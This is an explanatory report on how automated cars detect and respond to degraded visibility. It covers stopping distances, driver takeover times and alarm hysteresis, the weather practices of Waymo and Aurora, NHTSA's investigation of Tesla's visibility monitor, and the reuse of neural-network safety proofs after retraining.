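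From mildest to most severe, the car can slow down, rely more on another sensor, restrict its manoeuvres, ask the driver to take over, or stop in a minimal risk condition. More false alarms are acceptable when the response is mild, because easing off the accelerator for a few seconds does little harm, while an unnecessary stop on a motorway could kill someone. A carmaker can therefore set a low alarm threshold for slowing down and a much higher one for stopping.

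### Stopping from 30 m/s

Written with the car's deceleration, the stopping-distance formula from the stop-sign test becomes:

distance = v·t + v²/(2a)

A car travelling at speed v stops within a distance of vt + v²/(2a), where t is the delay before braking begins and a is the deceleration. With a = 4 m/s², which is firm braking but not an emergency stop, braking from 30 m/s takes 30²/8 = 112.5 metres. Suppose the monitor takes 1 second to detect the fog and the driver takes another 5 to act. The car travels 180 metres before it starts to brake, so the total stopping distance is 292.5 metres. If the car brakes by itself after the first second, the total is 142.5 metres.

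One second is a short time for detection, and the CUSUM monitor in the earlier motorway example took far longer. On a wet road, with the friction value from the NIST formula, the car could brake at only about 2.4 m/s², and braking alone would take 187 metres.

### Slowing down to match the visibility

The same formula gives the highest speed at which a car can stop within the distance V that it can see:

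v = −a·t + √(a²t² + 2aV)

With 100 metres of visibility and a delay of 1 second, this is −4 + √816, or about 24.6 m/s (88 km/h). The table also gives the speeds for a 6-second delay, when the car relies on the driver to brake.

| Visibility | Car brakes after 1 s | Driver brakes after 6 s |
|---|---|---|
| 165 m | 117 km/h | 70 km/h |
| 100 m | 88 km/h | 47 km/h |
| 50 m | 59 km/h | 26 km/h |

These speeds are too high if the network cannot detect objects at the limit of visibility, where only 5% of their contrast remains. When visibility is 100 metres, a network that needs 20% of the contrast detects objects only up to 54 metres away, and the maximum speed for a 1-second delay drops from 88 to 62 km/h. The carmaker should therefore calculate the speeds from the network's measured detection range instead of the visibility.

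Slowing down helps only if perception still works at short range, which it doesn't if the network fails to recognise a pedestrian in snow at any distance. It also creates a hazard when other drivers keep their speed. If the car is doing 60 km/h and the traffic behind it is doing 110 km/h, a following driver who can see only 50 metres ahead has less than four seconds to avoid a collision. Slowing gradually, with the rear fog lights on, reduces that risk.

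### Other sensors and fewer manoeuvres

The car can keep driving by relying more on radar in fog, or on lidar at night. Experts usually specify how weather affects each sensor, but the weather's effect on the neural network that interprets the sensor's data is harder to predict. Fraunhofer IKS's *New approach to mitigate the unknown environmental impact on perception* (2023) describes a system by Salvi, Weiß and Trapp that treats each network as a black box, learns from data how reliable it is under different conditions, and changes how the car combines its sensors when conditions change.

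In a driving case study, the institute reports a tenfold improvement in perception reliability under changing conditions such as rain, snow and fog. Its announcement doesn't define reliability or give the baseline, so it is hard to tell whether the system was very good or the fixed arrangement it replaced was very poor. The approach also depends on recognising the weather correctly, because a car that mistakes snow for fog may rely on the wrong sensor.

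Giving radar more weight can also make the car brake for false reflections that the camera would have ruled out.

Restricting manoeuvres helps because some need a much longer view than others. When a car overtakes on a two-way road at 25 m/s and another approaches at the same speed, the gap closes at 50 m/s. With 165 metres of visibility, they meet 3.3 seconds after they can first see each other. The car should therefore stop overtaking on such roads long before the fog is so thick that it has to stop driving altogether.

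Forbidding a manoeuvre works only if the car can manage without it. A car that is not allowed to change lanes can get stuck behind a broken-down lorry, or be unable to reach the hard shoulder when it needs to stop. The restriction should include an exception that lets the car pull off the road.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, nearly all in driving simulators. The studies measured takeover time from the request, or from the critical event itself, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The next table replaces the assumed 5 seconds with their average takeover times. It keeps the 1 second for detection and assumes the driver's first action is to brake at 4 m/s².

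| Situation | Mean takeover time | Total distance from 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| High urgency | 2.25 s | 210 m |
| Level 3 automation or higher | 2.80 s | 227 m |
| Driver holding a device | 3.61 s | 251 m |
| Low urgency | 3.95 s | 261 m |

Five seconds is therefore a cautious figure for an average driver, but Zhang and colleagues stress that collision risk depends on the slowest drivers. A review by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, includes a study in which older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. A driver two standard deviations slower than this average would take 8 seconds, and the car would need 383 metres. A driver who has fallen asleep may not respond at all.

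Real drivers may also be slower than those in experiments, who often take over several times in one session and were about a second faster the second time. But Liang and colleagues calculate an average takeover time of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in four manufacturers' vehicles. Those were probably test drivers watching the road, so the average is weak evidence of how quickly someone reading a phone would take over.

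In a small number of studies, drivers took over 1.4 seconds sooner after a warning with sound or vibration than after a purely visual one. At 30 m/s, a car travels 42 metres in that time. But a faster takeover isn't always safer, since some studies found that drivers under time pressure braked or steered dangerously hard.

Liang and colleagues list studies that recommend giving drivers 5 to 15 seconds to take over. Experiments often use 7 seconds, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 210 metres. If visibility is 100 metres, the car passes everything it could see at the time of the request within 3.3 seconds, and must drive on degraded perception for the remaining 3.7 seconds. A handover therefore suits dusk, or a boundary marked on the map, much better than a sudden fog bank.

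The car can reduce the danger by slowing down while it waits for the driver. If it brakes gently at 2 m/s² during the driver's 5 seconds, its speed falls to 20 m/s before the driver brakes harder, and the total distance drops from 292.5 to 205 metres.

Asking the driver to take over also assumes that the driver can see better than the car. That is true when dirt covers a camera, but much less so in dense fog.

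### Ignored alarms and hysteresis

Drivers who look up after an alarm and find nothing wrong come to expect that the next alarm will be false too. They may respond more slowly or switch the warning off. Drivers would learn to distrust the monitor in the earlier example within minutes, because it raises a false alarm every ten seconds. Even a correct alarm can seem false if it comes early, because the road still looks clear. Liang and colleagues cite this as a reason not to make the takeover time too long, since a driver who thinks the request is a false alarm may decide to ignore it.

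The car can avoid many of these alarms by responding to weak evidence itself, for example by slowing down a little, and warning the driver only when they have to act.

Alarms also multiply when a measurement hovers around a threshold. Suppose a driving function switches off below 100 metres of visibility, and the car estimates these values at ten-second intervals:

120, 104, 97, 103, 98, 106, 99, 131, 154 metres

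With a single threshold, the function switches off and on again three times in just over a minute. The driver has to take over each time it switches off.

Hysteresis prevents repeated switching by using a different threshold for switching back on. If the function switches off below 100 metres but returns only above 150 metres, it switches off once, at 97 metres, and on once, at 154 metres. It still reacts to the first drop as quickly as it would with a single threshold.

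The gap between the thresholds should be larger than the usual measurement error. For example, the 21% error in Ding and colleagues' least accurate fog test would make a true visibility of 100 metres look like anything from 83 to 127 metres, so a return threshold of 150 metres is high enough. However, the function then stays off at 131 metres, although it is allowed to drive in that visibility. The carmaker can also require the visibility to stay above 150 metres for a minute, so that a short gap in the fog doesn't switch the function on.

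### Stopping in fog on a motorway

A car that stops in its lane in fog becomes an obstacle that other drivers see too late. Suppose a driver following at 30 m/s sees the stationary car from 100 metres and reacts after 1.5 seconds. That leaves 55 metres for braking. Braking at 4 m/s², the driver would hit the car at about 77 km/h, and even emergency braking at 7 m/s² would only reduce the impact speed to about 41 km/h.

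Stopping on the hard shoulder or at the next exit is usually safer than stopping in the lane, but the car needs working perception until it gets there. At 15 m/s, it takes about 33 seconds to reach an exit 500 metres away. The monitor should therefore start the manoeuvre while the car can still detect the lane and nearby vehicles. Stopping in the lane makes sense only if the car's perception has become so poor that driving on would be more dangerous.

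### What driverless operators do

A driverless car can't hand over control to anyone inside, so operators rely heavily on keeping their cars out of weather the cars can't handle. Waymo (2019) said its cars would detect sudden extreme weather and stop safely until conditions improved. Waymo (2022) described using raindrops on the sensors' windows to classify the weather.

By October 2025, Waymo's cars drove in rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, according to the company's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025). Heating and automatic cleaning keep the sensors clear so that the cars don't have to pull over. When a car detects poor traction, it changes its speed, acceleration and braking, and it shares weather data with the rest of the fleet in its city. The shared data could warn later cars of a fog bank sooner than their own sensors can. Waymo was still preparing for harsher winters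 at the time. A spokesperson told Smart Cities Dive that the company would pause operations if snowfall exceeded what its technology could handle.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles over how its cars responded to flood water they had detected. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit detected flood water that it might not be able to cross. It slowed down but kept going, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when flooding was likely.

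Despite these restrictions, another empty Waymo got stuck in May when a downpour flooded streets in Atlanta, as the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (2026) reports.

Stopping for water can also cause problems. During a storm on 18 November 2026, a Waymo in San Francisco stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few passable lanes, according to Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*. The company had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, but it did not suspend service until around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*.

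Five days later, Waymo paused its Bay Area service at 4 a.m., before the next storm arrived. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) quotes the company as citing forecasts of severe rain, exceptionally high tides and official safety advice. Pausing early avoids stranding cars in traffic, but it depends on forecasts, which predict large storms much better than they predict a patch of fog on one stretch of road.

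Keeping vehicles off the road is also expensive. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, reports in its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) that bad weather constrained its Texas operations about 40% of the time in 2025. According to *Aurora's autonomous trucks are now driving at night*, its chief executive, Chris Urmson, said that year that a truck caught in sudden rain would pull off the road by itself and wait for rescue. By February 2026 the company had approved driverless operation in rain, fog and heavy wind. It had driven more than 250,000 driverless miles without a collision that it attributed to its system, but that record is weak evidence of safety in fog because weather had restricted the trucks for so much of 2025. In a later filing, Aurora said that its next software release would extend driverless operation to more severe rain.

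## What has the investigation of Tesla's visibility monitor found?

The US regulator NHTSA has identified nine crashes of Teslas that were using Full Self-Driving (FSD) in conditions such as glare, fog or airborne dust. In the crashes it reviewed, the cars' visibility monitor either failed to detect the conditions or warned the driver only just before impact. One crash killed a pedestrian. The investigation appeared to still be open in early December 2026, and NHTSA had not established that the monitor is defective.

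Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system, so the driver must supervise it. The monitor, which NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, is meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and alert the driver.

### From radar to cameras alone

In mid-2021, Tesla began switching from cameras combined with radar to cameras alone and developed the degradation detection system, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). A software update added the system to new and existing cars.

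The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. NHTSA does not say whether the report and the update are connected, though the timing suggests they are.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024 to investigate whether FSD might fail to react appropriately to reduced visibility. At that point it knew of four crashes and estimated that 2.4 million cars had FSD, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024).

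On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The opening summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers about 3.2 million cars, including newer model years. NHTSA has greatly narrowed the suspected defect and is now investigating whether the monitor fails to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) defines reduced visibility as conditions that the car cannot clear, and notes that headlights may clear darkness and wipers may clear general rain. The investigation therefore has little to do with ordinary darkness, although camera networks lost the most accuracy at night in the benchmark tests.

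### Late alerts and lost vehicles

NHTSA says the system "did not detect common roadway conditions that impaired its visibility", or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The agency has not published the time between alert and impact for each crash, so "immediately" could mean half a second or several seconds.

Tesla's answers also revealed more crashes in similar conditions, probably including some of the five that raised the count from four to nine. In each of these additional crashes, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* applies this finding to all the crashes, but the fatal crash involved a pedestrian.

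A monitor could use a rule against unexplained disappearances to catch cases where FSD detects a vehicle and then loses it. But if FSD never detects the vehicle, the monitor has to recognise the glare or fog instead. NHTSA doesn't say how many crashes were of each kind.

Tesla estimated that its update to the monitor "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. By that estimate, the update could have prevented at most three crashes, and perhaps fewer, because an earlier alert might still have come too late or the driver might have ignored it.

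NHTSA is concerned about both the original monitor and the updated one. It seems to have much less evidence about the updated version, because in March it still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that might be related.

The number of injuries is unclear. NHTSA's table lists two injury crashes but only one injury, while FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026), based on Reuters reporting, mentions a deadly crash and two others with injuries.

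### Crashes that may be missing

Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes that occurred with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. To find the relevant crashes, Tesla would need to know that FSD was on and that visibility was poor. If the monitor failed to detect the glare, its records would not help establish that visibility was poor.

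The sample also leaves out the monitor's successes. If it had warned 10,000 drivers in time and they had all avoided a crash, none of those cases would appear among the nine. The crashes are good evidence that the monitor can fail on real roads, but they can't be used to calculate its recall or false-alarm rate.

In its 2024 request, NHTSA counted a crash if FSD had been on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash began. The 2026 request shortened this window to 15 seconds but explicitly added crashes where only a later assessment found poor visibility. The new definition could therefore raise or lower the count even if the crashes themselves stayed the same.

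### The evidence NHTSA requested

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests, some with many parts, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The requests are a useful guide to the evidence that a visibility monitor needs, but they are not findings. In many of them, NHTSA asks whether a test or document exists.

NHTSA wants counts of true alarms, false alarms, missed cases and correct silences for two components, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". These are probably the original monitor and its update, although NHTSA doesn't say so. It also wants their alarm thresholds, with dates and reasons for any changes.

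For both components, Tesla must give the size of the training, validation and test sets and say how many examples contain fog, glare or airborne dust. It must also supply ten randomly chosen training examples of each condition that triggers the monitor. This information would help show whether the monitor missed glare because its training set contained too few examples of it.

The request for error counts doesn't explicitly include a breakdown by condition, so a serious weakness in one condition could go unnoticed. Suppose a test set has 900 cases of fog and 100 of glare. If the monitor detected 95% of the fog cases but only 20% of the glare cases, its overall recall would still be 87.5% (875 of 1,000).

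Even perfect fog detection would not show the driver whether FSD can still perceive the road, so NHTSA also asks for the greatest distance at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Tesla could use those distances to set the alarm to sound before the range becomes too short for the car's speed.

The request breaks the response into intervals. The next table uses invented times for a car travelling at 30 m/s.

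| Interval | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Glare comes into view until the system recognises it | 2.0 s | 60 m |
| Recognition until the alert | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| Alert until FSD disengages | 3.0 s | 90 m |

The car travels 165 metres in total, and the driver has no warning for the first 75. Each of the three intervals calls for a different remedy. Better training might shorten the first, and an earlier alert would shorten the second. Making FSD disengage sooner would shorten the third but give the driver less time to prepare.

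NHTSA asks separately how long the system takes to decide whether to stay engaged, and whether it brakes, slows down or steers before it disengages. For each crash, it asks for the number and type of visibility alerts, the time from the last alert to the crash, and the speed at impact. The answers would give measured times in place of the phrase "immediately before."

NHTSA also asked about changes since April 2023 that reduced false detections and unnecessary braking related to poor visibility, and it requested the error counts behind each change. If Tesla made the monitor less sensitive to reduce unnecessary slowdowns, the monitor may have begun to miss more real cases. That is only a possible explanation for the late alerts, and the error counts would help to test it.

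NHTSA also wants total mileage by month and driving mode, which would allow it to estimate crashes per mile with FSD on. It is not asking for mileage by weather, so it could not use this data to estimate crashes per mile in fog.

### A yellow alert without a sound

In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla why it did this, and what studies it did on how the change affects safety and drivers' ability to recognise that they need to intervene.

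A silent alert seems a poor choice if the driver has to act quickly, since drivers in the takeover experiments responded sooner to warnings with sound or vibration. A driver who is watching the road, as FSD requires, may also miss a new symbol on the screen. The change could still make sense if, for example, the monitor raised many false alarms, because drivers might have started to ignore a frequent chime.

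The change can't explain the fatal crash, which happened the year before. NHTSA has not said whether any of the other cars had the yellow alert when they crashed.

### Could the driver have noticed?

According to FOX 13 Seattle, Tesla says drivers must pay attention and intervene when necessary. This argument is somewhat convincing in fog, which the driver can see too, but less so in glare. The sun may blind a camera while a driver with sunglasses and a lowered visor can still see the road, so nothing in the driver's view would show that FSD has a problem. Electrek adds that condensation can form inside a camera's housing, where the driver won't notice it without looking at the camera images.

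Even a driver who sees the fog may not know that it is too dense for FSD. In 2024, NHTSA suggested that drivers in the four original crashes may not have known that they were responsible for selecting FSD's operational design domain (ODD), which meant deciding whether conditions were suitable without knowing FSD's exact limits.

Tesla's public statements may have made those limits harder to understand. The July request lists 15 examples, with questions for Tesla about whether each is accurate and whether it implies more capability than FSD has. In one, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied to a post about FSD's difficulties in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Another example is a statement that FSD can drive in whiteout conditions. The list also includes Tesla's website, where the requirement for active supervision appears in a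 footnote.

NHTSA has not found that these statements misled the drivers who crashed. It has asked Tesla for its research on what customers expect from FSD in poor visibility, which would be much better evidence than the statements alone.

### Direct photon counting

On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said it had developed a "direct photon-counting" capability. According to NHTSA, Tesla described it as a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation of its cameras in glare.

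The name "photon counting" suggests that the network uses readings from the image sensor before software processes them into a picture. This could help with some glare. For example, a sensor might record 4,096 levels of brightness while the picture has only 256, so two bright areas with different sensor readings could look identical in the picture. But photon counting can't recover detail where glare has saturated the sensor.

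More precise readings probably help less in fog. They might preserve some faint contrast, but fog and dust remove much of it before the light reaches the lens. Even if Tesla is right about glare, that is only part of the problem NHTSA is investigating.

Changing the camera data could also affect the monitor, because a threshold chosen for the old images may be wrong for the new ones. The July request covers whether Tesla adjusted its thresholds after introducing photon counting, which cars and software versions have the feature, and, for each crash, whether the car had it and whether it would have helped.

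Outsiders can't check much of Tesla's evidence. Tesla gave NHTSA data from photon counting in low visibility but asked the agency to keep it confidential. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), which covers the marked parts of its first reply, Tesla argued that publication would help competitors and that "nefarious actors" could use the information to damage its brand. Protecting technical details is reasonable, but Tesla could publish the monitor's error rates without revealing how it works.

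### Would radar have helped?

NHTSA's July request shows that the agency already had an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us" and was asking for the emails, test records and other material related to it. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) reports instead that NHTSA is demanding the document itself. NHTSA considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone. The title is suggestive, but it doesn't show what Tesla's tests found.

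Electrek, which is strongly critical of Tesla in this case, also reports that the company removed radar against the advice of its own engineers.

The available accounts of Musk's reasons are second-hand. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), a Chinese article labelled as AI-generated, reports Musk's view that conflicting sensor data confuses the system and is riskier than relying on one type of sensor. It adds that Tesla tried its own high-precision radar in some cars but decided that radar made the useful signal harder to separate from noise. *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (快科技, 2026), which retells Electrek's reporting, gives a different reason. Musk reportedly acknowledged in private messages that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no satisfactory radar was available.

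The first reason is an argument against combining sensors at all, while the second would no longer apply once a good enough radar existed.

Adding a sensor can make an estimate worse, as Musk argues, but only if the software combines the data badly. Suppose a camera's estimate of a pedestrian's sideways position has a typical error of 1 metre, a radar's estimate has a typical error of 4 metres, and the errors are independent. A simple average of the two has an error of √(1² + 4²)/2, or about 2.1 metres, roughly twice the camera's error. If the software gives the camera 16 times as much weight as the radar, the error is 0.97 metres, slightly better than the camera alone.

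In fog, the camera's error grows and the weights given to the sensors have to change. The car therefore needs to recognise degraded visibility whether or not it has radar. Removing radar prevents disagreements between the sensors, but those disagreements are a useful sign that the camera may be wrong.

Radar might well have helped in the crashes where FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, because vehicles usually reflect radar strongly, even in fog and glare. NHTSA has not concluded that radar would have prevented any of these crashes. It has asked Tesla for its validation work from before and after the 2021 switch, and for any comparisons between versions or configurations. A comparison on the same foggy roads, with and without radar, would be the most useful if Tesla has one.

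### The case in December 2026

Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. Possible fines were up to $27,874 per day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million. No reply appears to be public. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a defect finding, a recall or the end of the investigation, and 试驾备忘录 still described the investigation as under way on 5 December.

An engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or seeks a recall. Electrek says this stage typically takes up to 18 months, which would mean a decision by about September 2027.

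Meanwhile, Tesla began giving FSD version 15 to early-access users in November 2026. It claimed a 25-fold reduction in critical driver interventions, but Nedelea notes in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the company did not say what it was comparing the new version with. The claim also isn't specific to fog or glare, so even a large overall improvement would not show whether the new version warns drivers in time when its cameras can't see.

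## Does a safety proof survive new conditions and retraining?

A safety proof covers one set of inputs and one set of weights, the numbers a network learns in training. When either changes slightly, engineers can often reuse most of the old proof. In a 2020 test on a model car, proving the same property for a slightly wider range of inputs took at most 5.27% of the time the original proof took. A network that changes its own weights while driving is much harder to verify, because all the earlier tests and proofs apply to its old weights.

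### A proof with a condition the car can check

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, examined an Audi network that turns a camera image into the car's next waypoint and heading. They wanted to prove, for example, that the network never directs the car far left when the road bends right, but nobody can define a right-hand bend in pixels, and the whole network was too large to verify.

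They therefore started the proof at a layer near the output and drew a box around the activation values that the training images produced there. Because a plain box was often too loose to prove anything, they sometimes also recorded how much neighbouring neurons differed. Together, these limits define a region of familiar activations.

Next, they trained a small classifier to recognise right-hand bends from the same layer. A solver searched the region for activations that the classifier labels as a right-hand bend but that make the remaining layers output "far left". If there are none, the property holds for every image that the classifier labels as a right-hand bend and whose activations fall inside the region.

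The proof holds only while the activations stay inside the region, so a monitor has to check this during the drive. An alarm means that the proof no longer covers the output, though the output may still be correct. A proof for all possible images would not need this condition, but attempts at one failed because the solver always found counterexamples that looked nothing like a road, such as images without any texture.

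Cheng and colleagues used data from a stretch of the German A9 motorway to prove some properties of this kind, including the one about steering far left. They could not prove that the network never outputs a suggestion to drive straight on when the road bends right, and they suspect the network itself is the cause. The unproved property matters more because a car that drives straight on in a bend leaves the road.

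A classifier for vehicles in adjacent lanes did little better than chance. The network's late layers had probably discarded information about those vehicles because choosing a waypoint doesn't require it.

The classifier's mistakes also weaken the proof. If it misses a share γ of all images, the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ. Suppose 10% of images show a right-hand bend and the classifier misses 2% of those. Then γ is only 0.2%, but the proof leaves out one bend in fifty. In fog the classifier might miss far more bends, and the monitor would not detect this as long as the activations stayed inside the region.

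### From the network to the whole vehicle

Limiting a network's output does not by itself show that the vehicle is safe. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods that also model the controller and the vehicle's motion. Some use a perception contract, which limits how far the network's estimate may be from the true value. Engineers then prove that the vehicle stays safe as long as the contract holds. One project used contracts to find the light levels and sun angles in which an automated landing system is safe, starting from a wide range of conditions and narrowing it until the proof worked.

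A vehicle can't check such a contract while moving because it doesn't know its true state. Pasareanu, in *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, avoids this problem for TaxiNet, a network that helps guide a taxiing aircraft by estimating its distance from the centre line and its angle to that line from a camera image. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

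The analysis leaves out the network and allows its estimates to be arbitrarily wrong. It determines which sequences of estimates are safe, given how the controller responds and how the aircraft moves. Because the controller acts only on the estimates, a monitor can check the sequence without knowing the aircraft's true position. If the sequence is not among the safe ones, the aircraft switches to a fail-safe state.

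This approach tolerates harmless errors. For example, when the aircraft is well off the centre line and pointing at a sharp angle, the network may wrongly report either its position or its angle as normal, but not both.

A separate check on the network's activations accepted 9,125 of 11,108 images, or 82.1%. At that rate, in a car processing ten frames per second, the check would reject almost two frames every second. The aircraft therefore hands control to the pilot only after a set number of rejections.

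Mitra and colleagues warn that such guarantees hold only in a narrow operational design domain (ODD), because engineers build the model of perception from data they have already collected. They also describe transferring proofs between versions of a network as an important open question.

### The same network with a wider range of inputs

*Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) addresses two versions of this problem. In one, the network stays the same but has to handle a wider range of inputs, perhaps because the car has encountered unfamiliar images. In the other, engineers have also fine-tuned the network, which changes its weights slightly.

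They illustrate the first with a small network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between −1 and 1:

n₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂)

n₂ = ReLU(−2x₁ + x₂)

n₃ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

n₄ = ReLU(2n₁ + 2n₂ − n₃)

Bounding each neuron separately shows that n₁ and n₂ are each at most 3 and n₃ is at least 0, so n₄ is at most 2 × 3 + 2 × 3 − 0 = 12. The rest of the old proof shows that the later layers are safe for any n₄ between 0 and 12.

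If both inputs can reach 1.1, the maximum for n₁ and n₂ rises to 3.1, and the bound on n₄ rises to 12.4. The new n₄ bound is outside the range in the old proof, so it seems the engineers have to redo the proof from scratch.

But n₁ and n₂ can't both be 3.1, because n₁ reaches it only when x₁ is high and x₂ is low, and n₂ only when the opposite is true. An exact solver finds that the maximum of n₄ is 6.2, at x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1.1. Since 6.2 is well below 12, the old proof still covers everything after n₄. The solver had to analyse only the first two layers, which is much easier than analysing the whole network.

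Another shortcut uses the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. Suppose the constant is 100, the old outputs lie between 1 and 8, and the safe range is −10 to 10. If the ranges of two inputs widen from [1, 2] to [0.99, 2.01], each new point is within √(0.01² + 0.01²), or about 0.014, of an old one. Cheng and Yan round this up to 0.02. The output can then move by at most 100 × 0.02 = 2, so it stays between −1 and 10, which is within the safe range.

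This shortcut works only for very small changes. With the same constant, a distance of 0.03 would allow outputs up to 11, and the proof would fail. Fog can change a single pixel's brightness by 0.5, which would allow the output to change by 50.

### A retrained network

After fine-tuning, engineers can check the new network one layer at a time. The old proof contains a range of activations for each layer. If each new layer still maps its old input range into its old output range, the proof holds for the new network. The checks can run in parallel because none depends on the result of another.

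If one layer fails, the engineers have to enlarge its range. They then compute the resulting range at each later layer until one fits inside that layer's old range. In the worst case none does, and they have to verify the whole network from scratch.

Cheng and Yan tried this on a one-tenth-scale car that follows a race track. Its network turns a 224 × 224-pixel camera image into a waypoint. They fine-tuned the network four times in succession, and the property still held each time.

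| Time for the new proof, relative to the old one | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, wider inputs | 5.27% | 0.72% | 0.16% | 1.34% |
| Fine-tuned network | 37.52% | 4.19% | 4.68% | 8.52% |

The times for fine-tuned networks count only the slowest of the parallel checks, so the total computation may be greater. The saving was smallest in the first case because that network was already quick to verify.

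A more serious limitation is that the proofs leave out the early convolutional layers, which process the image, and cover only the layers after them. The researchers also kept the convolution weights fixed during fine-tuning. A carmaker that retrains a network for fog would probably want to change those early layers, which would change the activations for every image. The recorded region would then be out of date, even if the later layers stayed the same.

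### Widening the monitor after an alarm

Whenever an image produced an activation outside the recorded region while the model car was driving, the researchers widened the region to include it and repeated the proof. Similar images would then no longer trigger an alarm.

The new proof shows that the outputs stay within the stated limits throughout the wider region, but the output for the new image could still be wrong. For example, a waypoint can lie within the permitted range and still point to the wrong lane.

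In the earlier example of 1,000 frames, 40 of the monitor's 100 alarms were correct. If engineers widen the region to include all 100 flagged frames, they remove the 40 correct alarms along with the 60 false ones, and recall on the 1,000 frames falls from 80% to zero.

Widening a box also makes the monitor accept images that nobody has seen. The two-neuron box in the section on unfamiliar images was [0.2, 0.5] × [1.0, 1.4]. If a foggy frame produces (0.45, 1.7), extending the box to include that point increases its area by 75%. The monitor now also accepts (0.2, 1.7), although no recorded image produced values close to that point.

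Engineers should therefore label the flagged images and check the network's answers before widening the region. Correct answers can justify a wider region, but images the network got wrong should go into the training set, and the monitor should keep flagging similar images until a retrained network handles them. After each change, engineers should also measure the monitor's recall again, using failures that the old monitor caught.

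### What newer verifiers can reuse

Verifiers often spend much of their time trying combinations of on and off neurons. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that saves the combinations found to be impossible, so that later proofs can skip them.

In the earlier two-neuron network, for example, b = ReLU(2s − 1) is off for fog strengths s from 0 to 0.5. It is also off for any range within that one, such as 0 to 0.25, so the verifier can reuse the result. The result no longer holds if s can reach 1, or if retraining changes the neuron to ReLU(3s − 1), which switches on at s = 1/3.

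Elsaleh and colleagues therefore reuse results only for the same network and the same or a narrower question. Their method doesn't apply to either of Cheng and Yan's problems, but it suits proofs that split a range into smaller pieces. Reuse cut the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds on a spacecraft-docking problem split this way, and from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds in a test on handwritten digits. They also cite earlier tools for changed networks, such as IVAN, which uses the splits that worked for the old network to guide the proof for the new one.

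In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) studied a method closer to Cheng and Yan's. The verifier stores a range of activations at a middle layer, called a template, and proves that everything inside it leads to a safe output. If the activations in a later verification problem all fall inside the template, the verifier can stop at that layer.

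The saving depends on how often a template matches and how many layers remain after it. In a network with seven layers that take equal work, a template after layer 2 that matches half the questions saves 0.5 × 5/7, or 36%, of the work. A template after layer 5 that matches 90% saves 0.9 × 2/7, or 26%. Building and checking the templates also takes time, so using them can slow verification overall.

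Match rates varied widely with the network and its training. A template must be wide to cover many questions, but widening it leaves more neurons that could be either on or off, which loosens the bounds. The researchers' tool, FastCert, estimates the match rate beforehand and skips templates that are unlikely to help. On average, it was 1.13 times as fast as the earlier template method.

These gains are much smaller than those on the model car. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but a carmaker should not expect every new proof to take only 1% of the original time.

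### Limiting the update in advance

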